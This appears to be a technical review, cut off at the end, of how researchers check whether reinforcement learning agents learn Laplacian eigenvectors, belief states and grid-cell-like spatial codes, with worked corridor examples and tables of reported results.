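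The table also shows how these eigenvectors relate to the SR. If Te = μe, then T^t e = μ^t e, and summing the geometric series gives Me = e/(1 − γμ). M therefore has the same eigenvectors as T and L, and the smoothest ones have its largest eigenvalues. Neuroscientists have used these eigenvectors as a model of grid cells. As Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023) note in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, researchers sometimes define the Laplacian of a symmetric walk directly from the SR, as I − (1 − γ)M. A network that reproduces the eigenvectors perfectly could have learned them from any of these matrices, and only the eigenvalues would show which one.

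### A measure that tests only the subspace

Computing eigenvectors directly requires the whole matrix, but an agent usually sees only a sample of moves. Wu and colleagues train a network with d outputs, f₁ to f_d, to minimise the average squared change in its outputs from one state to the next:

½·E[ Σ (f_k(s) − f_k(s′))² ]

Constant outputs would bring this to zero, as constant features did for the usual successor-feature loss. To prevent that solution, a penalty pushes the outputs towards length 1 and towards being orthogonal to each other. If these constraints hold exactly, the lowest possible value is the sum of the d smallest eigenvalues. This loss is the graph drawing objective, which researchers first used to lay out graphs on a page.

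Wu and colleagues tested the method in FourRoom, a gridworld with 152 cells. An agent moved at random in episodes of 50 steps, and the network received each cell as an on-off signal, as (x, y) coordinates or as a small colour image. They converted the trained outputs into an orthonormal set and measured how far its graph drawing objective was above the lowest possible value. With all three kinds of input, this gap was smaller than for two earlier methods, one of which extracts the eigenvectors from a table of learned SRs.

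A gap of zero proves that the outputs span the right subspace, the set of all weighted sums of the d smoothest eigenvectors, but not that any single output is an eigenvector. For the corridor with d = 2, the correct outputs are (0.577, 0.577, 0.577) and (0.707, 0, −0.707), which contribute 0 and 0.5 to the objective. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives (0.908, 0.408, −0.092) and (−0.092, 0.408, 0.908). Each of these contributes 0.25, so the total is still 0.5 and the gap is zero. Neither is an eigenvector, because each is an even slope plus a constant, which makes its middle entry 0.408 instead of 0.

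This didn't matter for the use Wu and colleagues had in mind. Their stated goal was to find the eigenvectors up to a rotation, which leaves all distances between states unchanged. They rewarded agents both for reaching a goal and for getting closer to it in the learned representation. In two mazes where walls made the coordinates misleading, these agents learned faster than agents rewarded by distance in coordinates or only for reaching the goal.

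### Scoring each vector separately

Rotation matters when an agent uses the eigenvectors one at a time. In one method, the agent learns a separate behaviour, called an option, for moving towards states where each eigenvector's value is higher or lower. Smoother eigenvectors produce longer trips across the maze. If training has mixed the eigenvectors, the options lose this variety in trip length.

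In *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore compared each output with its own eigenvector:

SimGT = (1/d)·Σᵢ | Σₛ fᵢ(s)·eᵢ[s] |

If both vectors have length 1, the inner sum is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for orthogonal ones. SimGT averages the absolute similarities over the d outputs. In the corridor, the pair rotated by 45 degrees scores 0.707 and a pair in the wrong order scores 0, although the graph drawing gap is zero for both.

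Wang and colleagues trained networks with d = 10 in two gridworlds and two continuous mazes. Over three runs, the average SimGT scores were:

| Environment | Original objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|
| GridRoom, coordinates | 0.239 | 0.991 |
| GridMaze, coordinates | 0.220 | 0.962 |
| GridRoom, images | 0.310 | 0.985 |
| GridMaze, images | 0.229 | 0.984 |
| PointRoom (continuous) | 0.239 | 0.963 |
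| PointMaze (continuous) | 0.255 | 0.779 |

The scores in the middle column are consistent with the small gaps that Wu and colleagues found. If ten correct eigenvectors were rotated at random, their expected SimGT would be 0.26. The original objective scored between 0.22 and 0.31, about what one would expect if training had found the right subspace but stopped at an arbitrary rotation. In the two continuous mazes, the target is a numerical approximation, which may account for part of the shortfall in PointMaze.

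The new objective, which Wang and colleagues call the generalized graph drawing objective (GGDO), multiplies the terms for the d outputs by decreasing weights, such as d, d − 1, ..., 1. In the corridor, with weights 2 and 1, rotating the correct pair now raises the loss from 2 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 to 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. Wang and colleagues prove that the ordered eigenvectors are the only minimum, apart from their signs, if the d smallest eigenvalues are all different and the outputs stay within the right subspace. They checked both conditions in their gridworlds.

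The better vectors also changed how agents behaved. Options from the original objective all operated over similarly short stretches, and agents using them generally needed many steps to reach distant rooms. With options from the new objective, agents reached distant rooms in about as many steps as nearby ones.

Wang and colleagues also calculated the similarity between the outputs of different training runs, which requires no exact solution. The outputs were similar under the new objective and varied widely under the old one. In environments too large to solve exactly, variation between runs is a useful warning sign, although similar outputs can still be wrong.

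### ALLO and the failures of the weighted objective

Training may not reach the correct minimum of a loss, even when that minimum is unique. Gomez and colleagues prove that when a penalty replaces the strict constraints, as it does in practice, gradient descent on GGDO cannot converge exactly to the eigenvectors. The learned representation also depends on the strength of the penalty, and the best strength differs between environments. Earlier researchers chose the strength by measuring how similar the learned representation was to the exact eigenvectors. This requires knowing the eigenvectors, and it means that the same comparison is used both to tune the method and to evaluate it.

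Gomez and colleagues propose the augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective (ALLO). It penalises each output only for overlapping with earlier outputs, and a stop-gradient keeps this penalty from changing the earlier ones. The first output can then learn the smoothest pattern, the second the smoothest pattern orthogonal to the first, and so on. ALLO also adjusts a multiplier for each constraint during training until the constraint holds exactly. With a penalty alone, the outputs would be too short. For the corridor's second eigenvector, minimising 0.5q + (q − 1)², where q is the squared length of the output, gives q = 0.75 instead of 1. The multipliers correct this, and the multiplier for each output's length converges to −2 times the corresponding eigenvalue, so training recovers the eigenvalues too.

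They compared the two objectives in 12 environments with d = 11, a million sampled transitions and 60 random seeds. The settings for each method came from three environments and then stayed fixed. They repeated the experiment with images, using 50 to 60 seeds. The average cosine similarities to the exact eigenvectors were:

| Environment | Coordinates: ALLO | GGDO | Images: ALLO | GGDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
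| GridMaze-7 | 1.000 | 0.296 | 1.000 | 0.302 |
| GridMaze-9 | 0.999 | 0.376 | 0.999 | 0.377 |
| GridMaze-11 | – | – | 0.935 | 0.398 |
| GridMaze-17 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| GridMaze-19 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.979 | 0.948 |
| GridMaze-26 | 0.998 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.847 |
| GridMaze-32 | 0.991 | 0.801 | 0.620 | 0.581 |
| GridRoom-1 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.711 |
| GridRoom-4 | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.997 | 0.895 |
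| GridRoom-16 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.784 |
| GridRoom-32 | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.907 | 0.380 |
| GridRoom-64 | 0.992 | 0.762 | – | – |
| GridRoomSym-4 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.843 | 0.841 |

With coordinates, ALLO came close to the exact solution in 11 of the 12 environments. GGDO did well in several of them but failed in the two smallest mazes. In GridMaze-7, where GGDO scored 0.296, its eigenvalue estimates are zero from the fourth output onwards, as they would be if those outputs had become constant. Three good outputs out of 11 would give a score of about 0.27, so rotation is probably not the reason for the low score.

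Images were harder for ALLO as well. It came close to the exact solution in only six environments, and in GridMaze-32 it scored 0.620, with a standard deviation of 0.31 across seeds. The network found the right solution on some seeds, but on others its output collapsed to a constant. Gomez and colleagues kept the settings from the coordinate experiments and suspect that these caused the collapse. The loss still has the right solution, so these failures come from the optimisation.

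The eigenvalues were less accurate than the eigenvectors. For GridRoom-1, the first four distinct eigenvalues after zero are 0.0895, 0.1643, 0.2801 and 0.3277. These are the eigenvalues of I − (1 − γ)M for an open 15 × 15-cell room at γ = 0.9, so the exact target appears to come from the SR. ALLO's estimates were 12% to 19% too low, and those based on GGDO were 30% to 66% too low. ALLO's eigenvectors still scored 0.991 in this room, which is possible because matrices with different eigenvalues can have the same eigenvectors.

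### Sign, order and ties

An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector. In the corridor, (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) describe the same pattern, and either one can result from training or from an exact calculation. SimGT ignores this difference in sign by taking absolute values.

The order of the eigenvectors does matter for SimGT, because it compares each output with the eigenvector in the same position. Gomez and colleagues tested whether ALLO enforces this order by randomly shuffling the network's outputs every 20,000 training steps. The similarity recovered after every shuffle in all 12 environments, whereas it would have stayed low if a wrong order were stable. This agrees with their theorem that any ordering of the eigenvectors can be an equilibrium of training, but only the order from smoothest to roughest is stable.

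Both this theorem and the one by Wang and colleagues assume that no eigenvalue occurs twice. A square room violates this assumption. For example, an agent in a room of 2 × 2 cells might try to move up, down, left or right with equal probability and stay where it is when it hits a wall. One eigenvector then distinguishes left from right and another distinguishes top from bottom, and by symmetry both have eigenvalue 0.5. Any rotation of the two within the space they span is therefore an equally correct pair of eigenvectors, including a pair that runs along the diagonals.

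Suppose the exact calculation returns the constant vector, the left–right pattern and the top–bottom pattern, in that order. A network that learned the constant vector and the two diagonal patterns would have a SimGT of 0.80. A network that learned the same three vectors as the exact calculation, but with top–bottom before left–right, would score 0.33. Both networks minimize the loss exactly and give the same distances between cells.

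ALLO's one low score with coordinates was 0.841, in GridRoomSym-4, a symmetric arrangement of four rooms. Tied eigenvalues may explain it, since several of that environment's eigenvalues are equal to four decimal places. But the single room, GridRoom-1, also has at least three pairs of equal eigenvalues, and ALLO scored 0.991 there with both coordinates and images. Gomez and colleagues may therefore have adjusted the scoring for exact ties, though their description of the comparison doesn't mention doing so.

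GridRoomSym-4 also has four nearly equal eigenvalues: 0.4502, 0.4507, 0.4507 and 0.4512. Mixing their eigenvectors hardly changes the loss, so minimizing the loss does little to separate them. If the scoring allowed for exact ties and training rotated these four eigenvectors at random, the expected score would be 0.83. The four scores in the table are between 0.83 and 0.84, so both methods may have solved this environment almost as well as training on this loss allows.

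### A target built into the loss

A similarity of 0.99 shows that ALLO's optimisation worked, because its loss has the ordered eigenvectors as its only stable solution when no eigenvalues are tied. The correlation of about 0.33 that Chua and colleagues found between successor features and the SR is far lower, but it measures something different, because any match in their agent had to emerge from learning about reward.

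This is unusually strong evidence for that purpose because the experimenters know from proofs what the network should output, can calculate it exactly, and compare each output separately, without a decoder. Random weights applied to coordinates also produce fairly smooth functions of position, but smoothness alone is very unlikely to put 11 outputs in the right order with an average similarity of 0.99.

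### Checks in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work often relies on ALLO without repeating the comparison in a gridworld. *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* (2026) describes ALLO as recovering the true eigenvectors and eigenvalues with little tuning, citing Gomez and colleagues. In *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*, Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) use a representation trained with ALLO to plan routes through mazes. Their evidence for the representation is a map of distances, clusters that follow the environment's layout, and better performance than common baselines on a selection of navigation tasks.

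Their planner divides each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, so it needs the individual eigenvectors and eigenvalues. If the vectors were rotated, there would be no correct eigenvalue to divide each one by. After this division, squared distances are proportional to commute time, the expected number of steps a random walk takes to reach another state and return. In the corridor, the squared distance between the two end cells is 4. Multiplying by 3, the total weight of the graph, gives a commute time of 12 steps, which a direct calculation confirms. ALLO's eigenvalue errors also affect these distances, although an error of the same proportion in every eigenvalue would change only their scale.

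*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) also uses a learned Laplacian representation to measure distances, in this case between state-action pairs. According to the paper, computing the eigenvectors exactly is usually infeasible for large graphs with unknown transitions, so a score like SimGT has no exact target.

Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026) return to the graph drawing gap in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They study agents that estimate values as weighted sums of k learned vectors, and for this the subspace is enough. They prove that the error in the values is at most

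‖r̄‖·√(1/(λ₂λ_{k+1})) + ‖v‖·√(2ε/(λ_{k+1} − λ_k)).

Here r̄ is the reward minus its long-run average, v is the true value function, λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues in increasing order, and ε bounds the gap. The first term is the error from keeping only k eigenvectors, and it grows when narrow passages make λ₂ small. The second is the error from learning them imperfectly. It has no finite bound if λ_k = λ_{k+1}, because the cut-off then separates eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue. This happens in the 2 × 2 room with k = 2, where even the correct subspace would be ambiguous.

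Giorgi and colleagues also warn that researchers can easily misread the usual formula for walks that aren't symmetric. Many papers replace T with the average of T and its transpose. This average isn't always doubly stochastic, meaning that its rows and columns all sum to 1, although *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) states that it is. If the agent in the corridor moves right with probability 2/3 and left with probability 1/3, the rows of the average sum to 5/6, 1 and 7/6, so the constant vector is no longer an eigenvector. Yet a network trained on sampled moves can reduce the squared changes in its output to zero by producing a constant. An experimenter who used the plain average as the target would therefore mark a correctly trained network as wrong. Giorgi and colleagues recommend weighting the reversed moves by how often the agent visits each state, which restores the constant eigenvector.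 The original definition by Wu and colleagues already included these weights.

Without symmetry, the Laplacian representation and the SR can also differ. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) derives the features that give the best expected performance on several families of random tasks, assuming the agent stays close to a reference policy. In deterministic environments with γ close to 1, these are the top eigenvectors of the average of the SR and its time-reversed counterpart. The Laplacian representation instead averages the forward and reversed moves before inverting the matrix, which generally gives different vectors. A network could therefore match the Laplacian eigenvectors exactly and still not have the best features for new tasks.

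## Belief states in recurrent agents

The networks in the Laplacian experiments received the full state as input. Many agents do not, because different places look the same or a sensor makes mistakes. These agents face a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the environment has a state at every step but the agent receives only an observation whose probability depends on that state.

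An agent often cannot act well on a single observation, so it needs a memory. A recurrent neural network carries a vector of activations from each step to the next and updates it with every new observation. Researchers usually call this vector the hidden state, but the term "memory vector" avoids confusion with the hidden state of the environment.

The exact target for comparison is the belief state, the probability of each state given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Bayes' rule updates it after every step. If the agent takes action a and then observes o, its belief b becomes

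b′(s′) = O(o | s′) · Σₛ T_a(s, s′)·b(s) / Z

Here T_a(s, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, O(o | s′) is the probability of observing o in s′, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

### A corridor with a noisy sensor

Suppose the agent in the three-cell corridor can't see which cell it is in. It has a sensor that reports "end" or "middle" and is right 80% of the time. The agent starts with no information, reads "end", moves right and reads "middle":

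| Event | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Sensor reports "end" | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| Agent moves right | 0 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| Sensor reports "middle" | 0 | 0.762 | 0.238 |

After the move, the probability of cell 3 is the sum of the previous probabilities of cells 2 and 3, because an agent in cell 3 hits the wall and stays there. To account for the last reading, we multiply the probability of cell 2 by 0.8 and that of cell 3 by 0.2, then divide each by their total to get the final row. Without the earlier history, the same reading would have given cell 2 a probability of only 0.667.

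If the agent moves right once more, it must be in cell 3, because two moves to the right reach that cell from any cell. Histories with different readings therefore lead to the same belief. A network that stored every reading would still have a different memory vector for each history, so its memory would contain the belief and extra information about past readings.

### Why a network might learn the belief

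The belief is a sufficient statistic, so the best action and its value depend on the history only through the belief. For this reason, *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) calls the belief "the natural state variable for control". But the usual losses don't include a term for it. Q-learning, for example, penalises only errors in predicted reward, and the agent doesn't know the rules needed to compute the belief.

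Predicting values at every step still creates indirect pressure to track beliefs. In the earlier example where the agent always moves right, the three cells have values of 0.5, 1 and 2. If the network doesn't receive the reward as input, the value of a belief is the probability-weighted average of these. An agent that is certain it is in cell 2 has a value of 1, and so does an agent that gives cell 1 a probability of 2/3 and cell 3 a probability of 1/3. After the next move, however, their values are 2 and 1.333. To predict both steps correctly, a network has to distinguish the two beliefs at the first step, even though its output there is the same for both.

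A belief state is sufficient for acting optimally, but an agent may not need all of it, because a network can ignore any part of the state that never affects reward. The belief could also be present without training having produced it, because a network that simply stored the whole history would contain it too.

### Early probes

Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, looked for beliefs in recurrent networks that learned from observations, without reward. In their simplest example, an agent moved and turned at random in a square gridworld room and saw only the 5 × 5 cells around it. The network learned to distinguish real future observations, up to 30 steps ahead, from randomly chosen ones. The researchers then trained a separate classifier to predict the agent's position and heading from the network's memory vector.

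A classifier can reveal a belief even if it is trained only on true positions. The agent is in cell 2 in 76% of all corridor runs with the history in the table, so the classifier does best by giving that cell a probability of 0.76. In the gridworld, the classifier's probabilities were spread over many cells at first. They narrowed to three neighbouring states when the agent saw the top wall at step 32, and settled on one about 20 steps later.

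An exact belief should change in much this way, but Guo and colleagues present the example as qualitative evidence. They scored their classifiers against the true state, not the exact belief. They also found that in a 3D room where objects never moved, the classifier predicted the objects' positions well from every network's memory, most likely because the classifier itself had memorised them.

Another of their experiments suggests that networks retain information when their training makes it useful. Two small 3D rooms each contained two objects in random positions. In one room, the agent couldn't interact with the objects, and the network's memory no longer held their positions as soon as they were out of view. In the other, touching an object teleported the agent back to its starting point, and the memory retained the objects' positions. For the method that learned best in the teleporting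 room, the classifier's loss was 0.164 without teleporting and 0.086 with it.

### Mutual information in Q-learning agents

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested whether reward alone leads to beliefs. They used Q-learning to train recurrent networks that received the previous action and the current observation. They compared five recurrent cell designs, including the widely used LSTM and GRU, and trained each four times.

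The main environment was the T-Maze, a long corridor that ends in a junction with a treasure either above or below it. The agent learns which from a cue at the start, and after that it sees only "corridor" or "junction". It earns 4 for finding the treasure and loses 0.1 for walking into a wall. In the deterministic version, the cue and the moves so far determine the state, so the exact belief is always certain. To track it, the agent has to remember the cue and keep track of its position. In the stochastic version, the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time, which creates uncertainty about the state.

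Lambrechts and colleagues also used the Mountain Hike, where an agent crosses a landscape and senses only its approximate altitude. In a harder version, the Varying Mountain Hike, the agent also doesn't know which way it is facing. The positions are continuous, so here the researchers approximated the belief with a set of sampled states.

They compared the memory vector h with the belief b by mutual information:

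I(h; b) = E[ log₂( p(h, b) / (p(h)·p(b)) ) ]

The mutual information between the memory vector and the belief is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the two are independent, and it equals the entropy of the belief if the memory vector completely determines the belief. A T-Maze with a corridor of length 50 has 102 non-terminal states, which an optimal agent visits equally often, so the maximum is log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits.

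The formula requires probabilities that are unknown for a neural network, so Lambrechts and colleagues trained a second network to give high scores to real pairs of h and b and low scores to shuffled pairs. They then estimated a lower bound on the mutual information by taking the average score on real pairs and subtracting the logarithm of the average exponentiated score on shuffled pairs.

Mutual information stays the same under any reversible change of coordinates, so it avoids the problem that arose with learned successor features. But it doesn't show how the network arranges the information, or whether the rest of the network could easily extract it.

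The estimates generally rose during training along with the agents' returns (their total discounted rewards). The best agents reached about 6.5 of the possible 6.67 bits in the T-Maze of length 50, and about 7.0 of 7.66 at length 100. The estimates and the returns had these correlations:

| Environment | Linear, all cell designs | Rank, all cell designs | Rank, lowest and highest design |
|---|---|---|---|
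| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.40 to 0.78 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| Stochastic T-Maze | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.37 to 0.66 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.59 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.23 to 0.69 |

These correlations include measurements from the whole of training, so any two quantities that improve during training would correlate, even if neither affected the other. Comparing designs at the same stage of training helps somewhat. In the T-Mazes, for example, the LSTM struggled to earn a high return and also had low mutual information. But slow learning may cause a design to lag on both measures.

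Lambrechts and colleagues also observe that no network with less than 5 bits of information about the belief reached the maximum return in the deterministic T-Mazes. Optimal behaviour requires far less. The agent only has to remember the cue, because it can tell from its current observation when it has reached the junction. In a maze of length 50, the cue and the current observation together provide about 1.3 bits about the belief.

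To predict the Q-values, the agent has to keep track of its position, because with a discount factor of 0.98 the value of the best action rises from 1.46 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction. The extra bits of information therefore probably come from the choice of loss. An agent trained to choose actions without predicting values might have far fewer, although Lambrechts and colleagues expect similar results for other algorithms.

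### The effect of the agent's policy

Mutual information also depends on which histories the agent produces, and the main experiments generated these with each agent's current policy. An untrained agent that keeps walking into the left wall never leaves the first cell. Only two beliefs are then possible, one for each cue, so the mutual information can't exceed 1 bit. When the agent starts to walk down the corridor, the maximum rises towards 6.67 bits. The measured information could therefore increase because the agent visits more cells, even if its memory doesn't improve.

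An experiment in Appendix F of the paper helps rule this out, though Lambrechts and colleagues designed it to test whether the results generalise to other policies. They trained the GRU agents as before, but during measurement they replaced between 0% and 100% of each agent's actions with random ones, in steps of 20%. At 100%, the actions don't depend on the network, so the mix of histories is the same at every stage of training.

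The mutual information still rose during training at every level of action randomness, including 100%, so the networks had changed how they processed the same kinds of history. It was lower when more actions were random, which means the agents encoded the belief best on histories like those their own policies produced. Lambrechts and colleagues attribute the generalisation partly to exploration, which exposed the networks to varied histories during training.

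### Relevant and irrelevant variables

If training only improved a network's general memory, information about every hidden variable should increase. Lambrechts and colleagues tested this by adding one or four variables that followed random walks and had no effect on reward. The agent received a noisy observation of each. An exact belief must include these variables, but an agent can maximize reward without tracking them.

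As training progressed, the GRU encoded more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones, in both the T-Maze and the Mountain Hike. With four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, it still encoded more information about them than about the relevant state, because four random walks have much higher entropy. The other network designs generally showed the same pattern, except for the BRC in the T-Maze. Its information about the irrelevant variables didn't fall, and with four of them it also failed to earn a high return.

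Shorter episodes could explain part of the decrease. An agent that goes straight to the treasure finishes the T-Maze in 51 steps instead of wandering for up to 150, and a random walk spreads out less in that time. But the information about irrelevant variables kept falling long after the agents had reached the optimal policy, when episode length should no longer have changed much.

This is the best evidence in the paper that reward shaped the memory. The sufficiency argument implies that the memory should favour variables that affect reward, whereas there is no reason to expect this of random weights. However, the estimate is only a lower bound, so some of the information that appears lost may only have become harder to extract.

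### Beliefs in untrained networks

Lambrechts and colleagues don't discuss networks with random weights as a separate control. In principle, such a network could have the maximum mutual information between its memory and the belief before any training if it produced a different memory vector for every history, because each history determines one belief.

In practice, random networks also forget. If the effect of the T-Maze's cue on the memory vector halved at every step, it would shrink by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 steps, and rounding errors would probably hide it. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of the belief an untrained network contains in each case.

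Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) made this measurement in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, modelling experiments in which mice smelled an odour and received a liquid reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The reward always came in Task 1, but it did not come in 10% of trials in Task 2. The exact belief is a probability distribution over 25 states, which represent the time since the odour or the time spent waiting for the next one. In Task 2, the probability that a reward is still coming is 0.9 just after the odour and falls to 0.82 if half of the possible reward times pass without a reward.

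Their networks took no actions and learned only to predict value, by the same kind of correction rule that many reinforcement learning agents use. Hennig and colleagues then fitted a linear regression from the activity of 50 recurrent units to the 25 probabilities. They measured how much of the variance in the beliefs it explained on new trials, averaged over 12 networks:

| Network | Task 1 | Task 2 |
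|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Trained | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The standard errors were at most 0.02, so the gains are reliable. A network could predict value, which is a single number, without arranging its activity to match 25 probabilities. But the untrained networks already scored about 60% as high as the trained ones.

Hennig and colleagues compared networks with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 units and found that the scores also depended on size. Trained networks with only two units predicted value accurately, but their activity matched the beliefs much less well than that of larger networks, so the task did not require representing the full belief. Untrained networks also generally improved with size, because more random units give a regression more signals to combine.

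They then set the random weights differently, using a gain that controls how long activity lasts after an input. For a range of gains, training only the final layer predicted value nearly as well as training the full network, and a linear readout could also recover beliefs. Improvement over an untrained network therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of initial weights. A poor choice lowers the baseline and makes the effect of training look large.

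A recurrent network can hold exact beliefs even if it has never learned from reward. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) construct a linear network that reproduces the belief's logits (the logarithms of its probabilities, up to a constant) when transitions are deterministic. When an agent stands still in the corridor, for example, a linear network can update the belief by addition. Every "end" reading multiplies the odds of cell 1 against cell 2 by 4, which adds log 4 to their logarithm, and every "middle" reading subtracts the same amount.

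Zhao and colleagues derive the weights from the environment's rules, so their construction isn't a random network, but it shows a limitation of the regression that Hennig and colleagues used. A network containing perfect logits would generally score below 1 on that regression, because no linear formula turns logits into probabilities.

### Comparing how memory changes over time

Hennig and colleagues also compared how the network's activity and the belief change after an input. With no new odour or reward, both should eventually settle into a resting state that corresponds to waiting for the next odour. In Task 2, the belief takes about 15 steps of 0.2 seconds to return to this state after an odour if no reward follows, and about 10 steps after a reward. The activity of a network that tracks the belief should therefore take longer to settle after an odour than after a reward.

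Every trained network passed this test, and untrained networks did not. The random networks with the best gain took about 200 steps to settle after either input. Hennig and colleagues conclude that these dynamics distinguish trained from untrained networks more reliably than decoding does.

Trained networks of every size passed the test, including those with two units, whose activity encoded the beliefs poorly. To predict value, a network has to track how long a reward may still arrive, and this alone could produce the longer response to the odour. The test therefore shows that a network has learned the timing of the task, which is only part of the belief.

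### Agents that learn within an episode

In an earlier study, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared both the behaviour and the memory of LSTM networks with an exact solution. They used meta-learning, training the networks on families of tasks so that each network had to work out the details of a new task from experience within a 20-step episode. Each task's hidden state, such as the bias of a coin, stays fixed for the episode.

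If a coin's bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the exact belief about it depends only on how many heads and tails have been thrown. After heads, tails and heads, the probability that the next throw is heads is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payouts. Only the bandit agents learned from reward. After training, the networks' predictions and earnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal agents.

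To compare the memories, the researchers trained a small network to translate the recurrent agent's memory vector into the optimal agent's statistics, such as the counts of heads and tails. On new episodes, they measured the error in the translated statistics and the difference between the recurrent agent's output and the output the optimal agent would give from those statistics. Both were low for trained recurrent agents, so the statistics recovered from the memory also accounted for what the agents did.

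In the bandit tasks, the translation error was often about as low for untrained networks as for trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network gives almost every history its own memory vector. Both networks received the trained agent's actions and rewards as input, so a difference in policy can't explain the result. But an untrained network's outputs are arbitrary, so low errors on both measures are much better evidence than a low translation error alone.

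Translation in the opposite direction was less successful. When the researchers converted the optimal agent's statistics into a memory vector and placed it in the trained network, the outputs weren't always accurate. They attribute this to the network storing more information than it needs. For example, it may have different memory vectors for heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads, and the counts alone can't determine which one to restore. The method may also contribute, because it translated only two to four components of the memory and set the others to their averages.

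### Recent work on beliefs and control

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) applies the idea of belief states to transformers trained to predict the next token, rather than to earn reward, in games with chance and hidden information. The paper argues that if a transformer stores its belief, a linear probe should be able to recover predictions from it, because the probability of each observation is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief.

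A network may need only part of the belief to predict accurately, so accurate predictions don't show that it represents the whole belief. In the corridor, a stationary agent that is certain it is in cell 1 expects the reading "end" with probability 0.8, and so does one that is certain it is in cell 3. A probe that recovers this prediction can't show whether the network distinguishes the two ends.

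*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives agents the belief directly, as a set of sampled states. It compares several ways of encoding these states on eight tasks, using the same learning algorithm and policy network throughout. Encodings that reconstructed the belief well were not always good inputs for control. Pretraining the encoder on the parts of the belief that mattered for decisions greatly improved performance on some tasks. But it could hurt performance when the encoder discarded information about uncertainty, because an agent needs that information to decide when to look for more evidence.

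## Spatial codes in trained and untrained networks

Some researchers compare agents' internal representations with activity in rat brains instead of with an exact solution. They record each unit's activity while the agent moves around and look for the patterns that neuroscientists have found in rats.

### Place cells, grid cells and the SR

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in one place, or sometimes in several. A grid cell, in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex, fires at many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells belong to modules whose cells share the same lattice spacing, and this spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* recounts that, after the discovery of place cells, O'Keefe and Nadel argued that the hippocampus functions as a "cognitive map", an idea the psychologist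 Tolman had proposed to explain how rats navigate mazes.

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, connected both cell types to the SR. They proposed that a place cell's activity across locations resembles a column of M. For the agent that always moves right along the three-cell corridor, the column for cell 2 is (0.5, 1, 0), so a neuron with this pattern of activity would start firing in cell 1, before the agent reached cell 2. Place fields stretch backwards in this way when rats run repeatedly along a track.

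They also proposed that grid cells resemble the eigenvectors of M. For a random walk in a long corridor, these eigenvectors are waves, and the rougher ones have more peaks. The match with grid cells is only approximate. In a square room, the eigenvectors can be written as a horizontal wave multiplied by a vertical one, so their peaks form a square lattice rather than the triangular one found in real grid cells.

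If these proposals are right, grid-like units in a trained agent would suggest that it has learned a map. DeepMind drew a similar conclusion from its own navigating agent, calling the results compelling support for the theory that grid cells provide "a concept of space". It added that neuroscience makes such agents easier to interpret because it offers clues about what to look for.

### Grid-like units in a navigating agent

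Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) introduced the agent in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*. They first trained a recurrent network on path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements. The network received the speed and turning rate of a simulated rat in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. Its 128 recurrent units fed a linear layer of 512 units, which fed outputs trained to match the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. During training, dropout randomly silenced half of the linear units at each step.

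After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's average position error was 16 cm, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. Always guessing the centre of the arena would give an error of about 84 cm if the rat's final position were equally likely to be anywhere.

To find grid-like units, Banino and colleagues divided the arena into 32 × 32 bins and averaged each unit's activity in every bin. They then computed a gridness score from the correlations between this map and shifted copies of itself. The score is high if the pattern of correlations looks the same after a rotation of 60 or 120 degrees but different after one of 30, 90 or 150 degrees, as it does for a triangular lattice.

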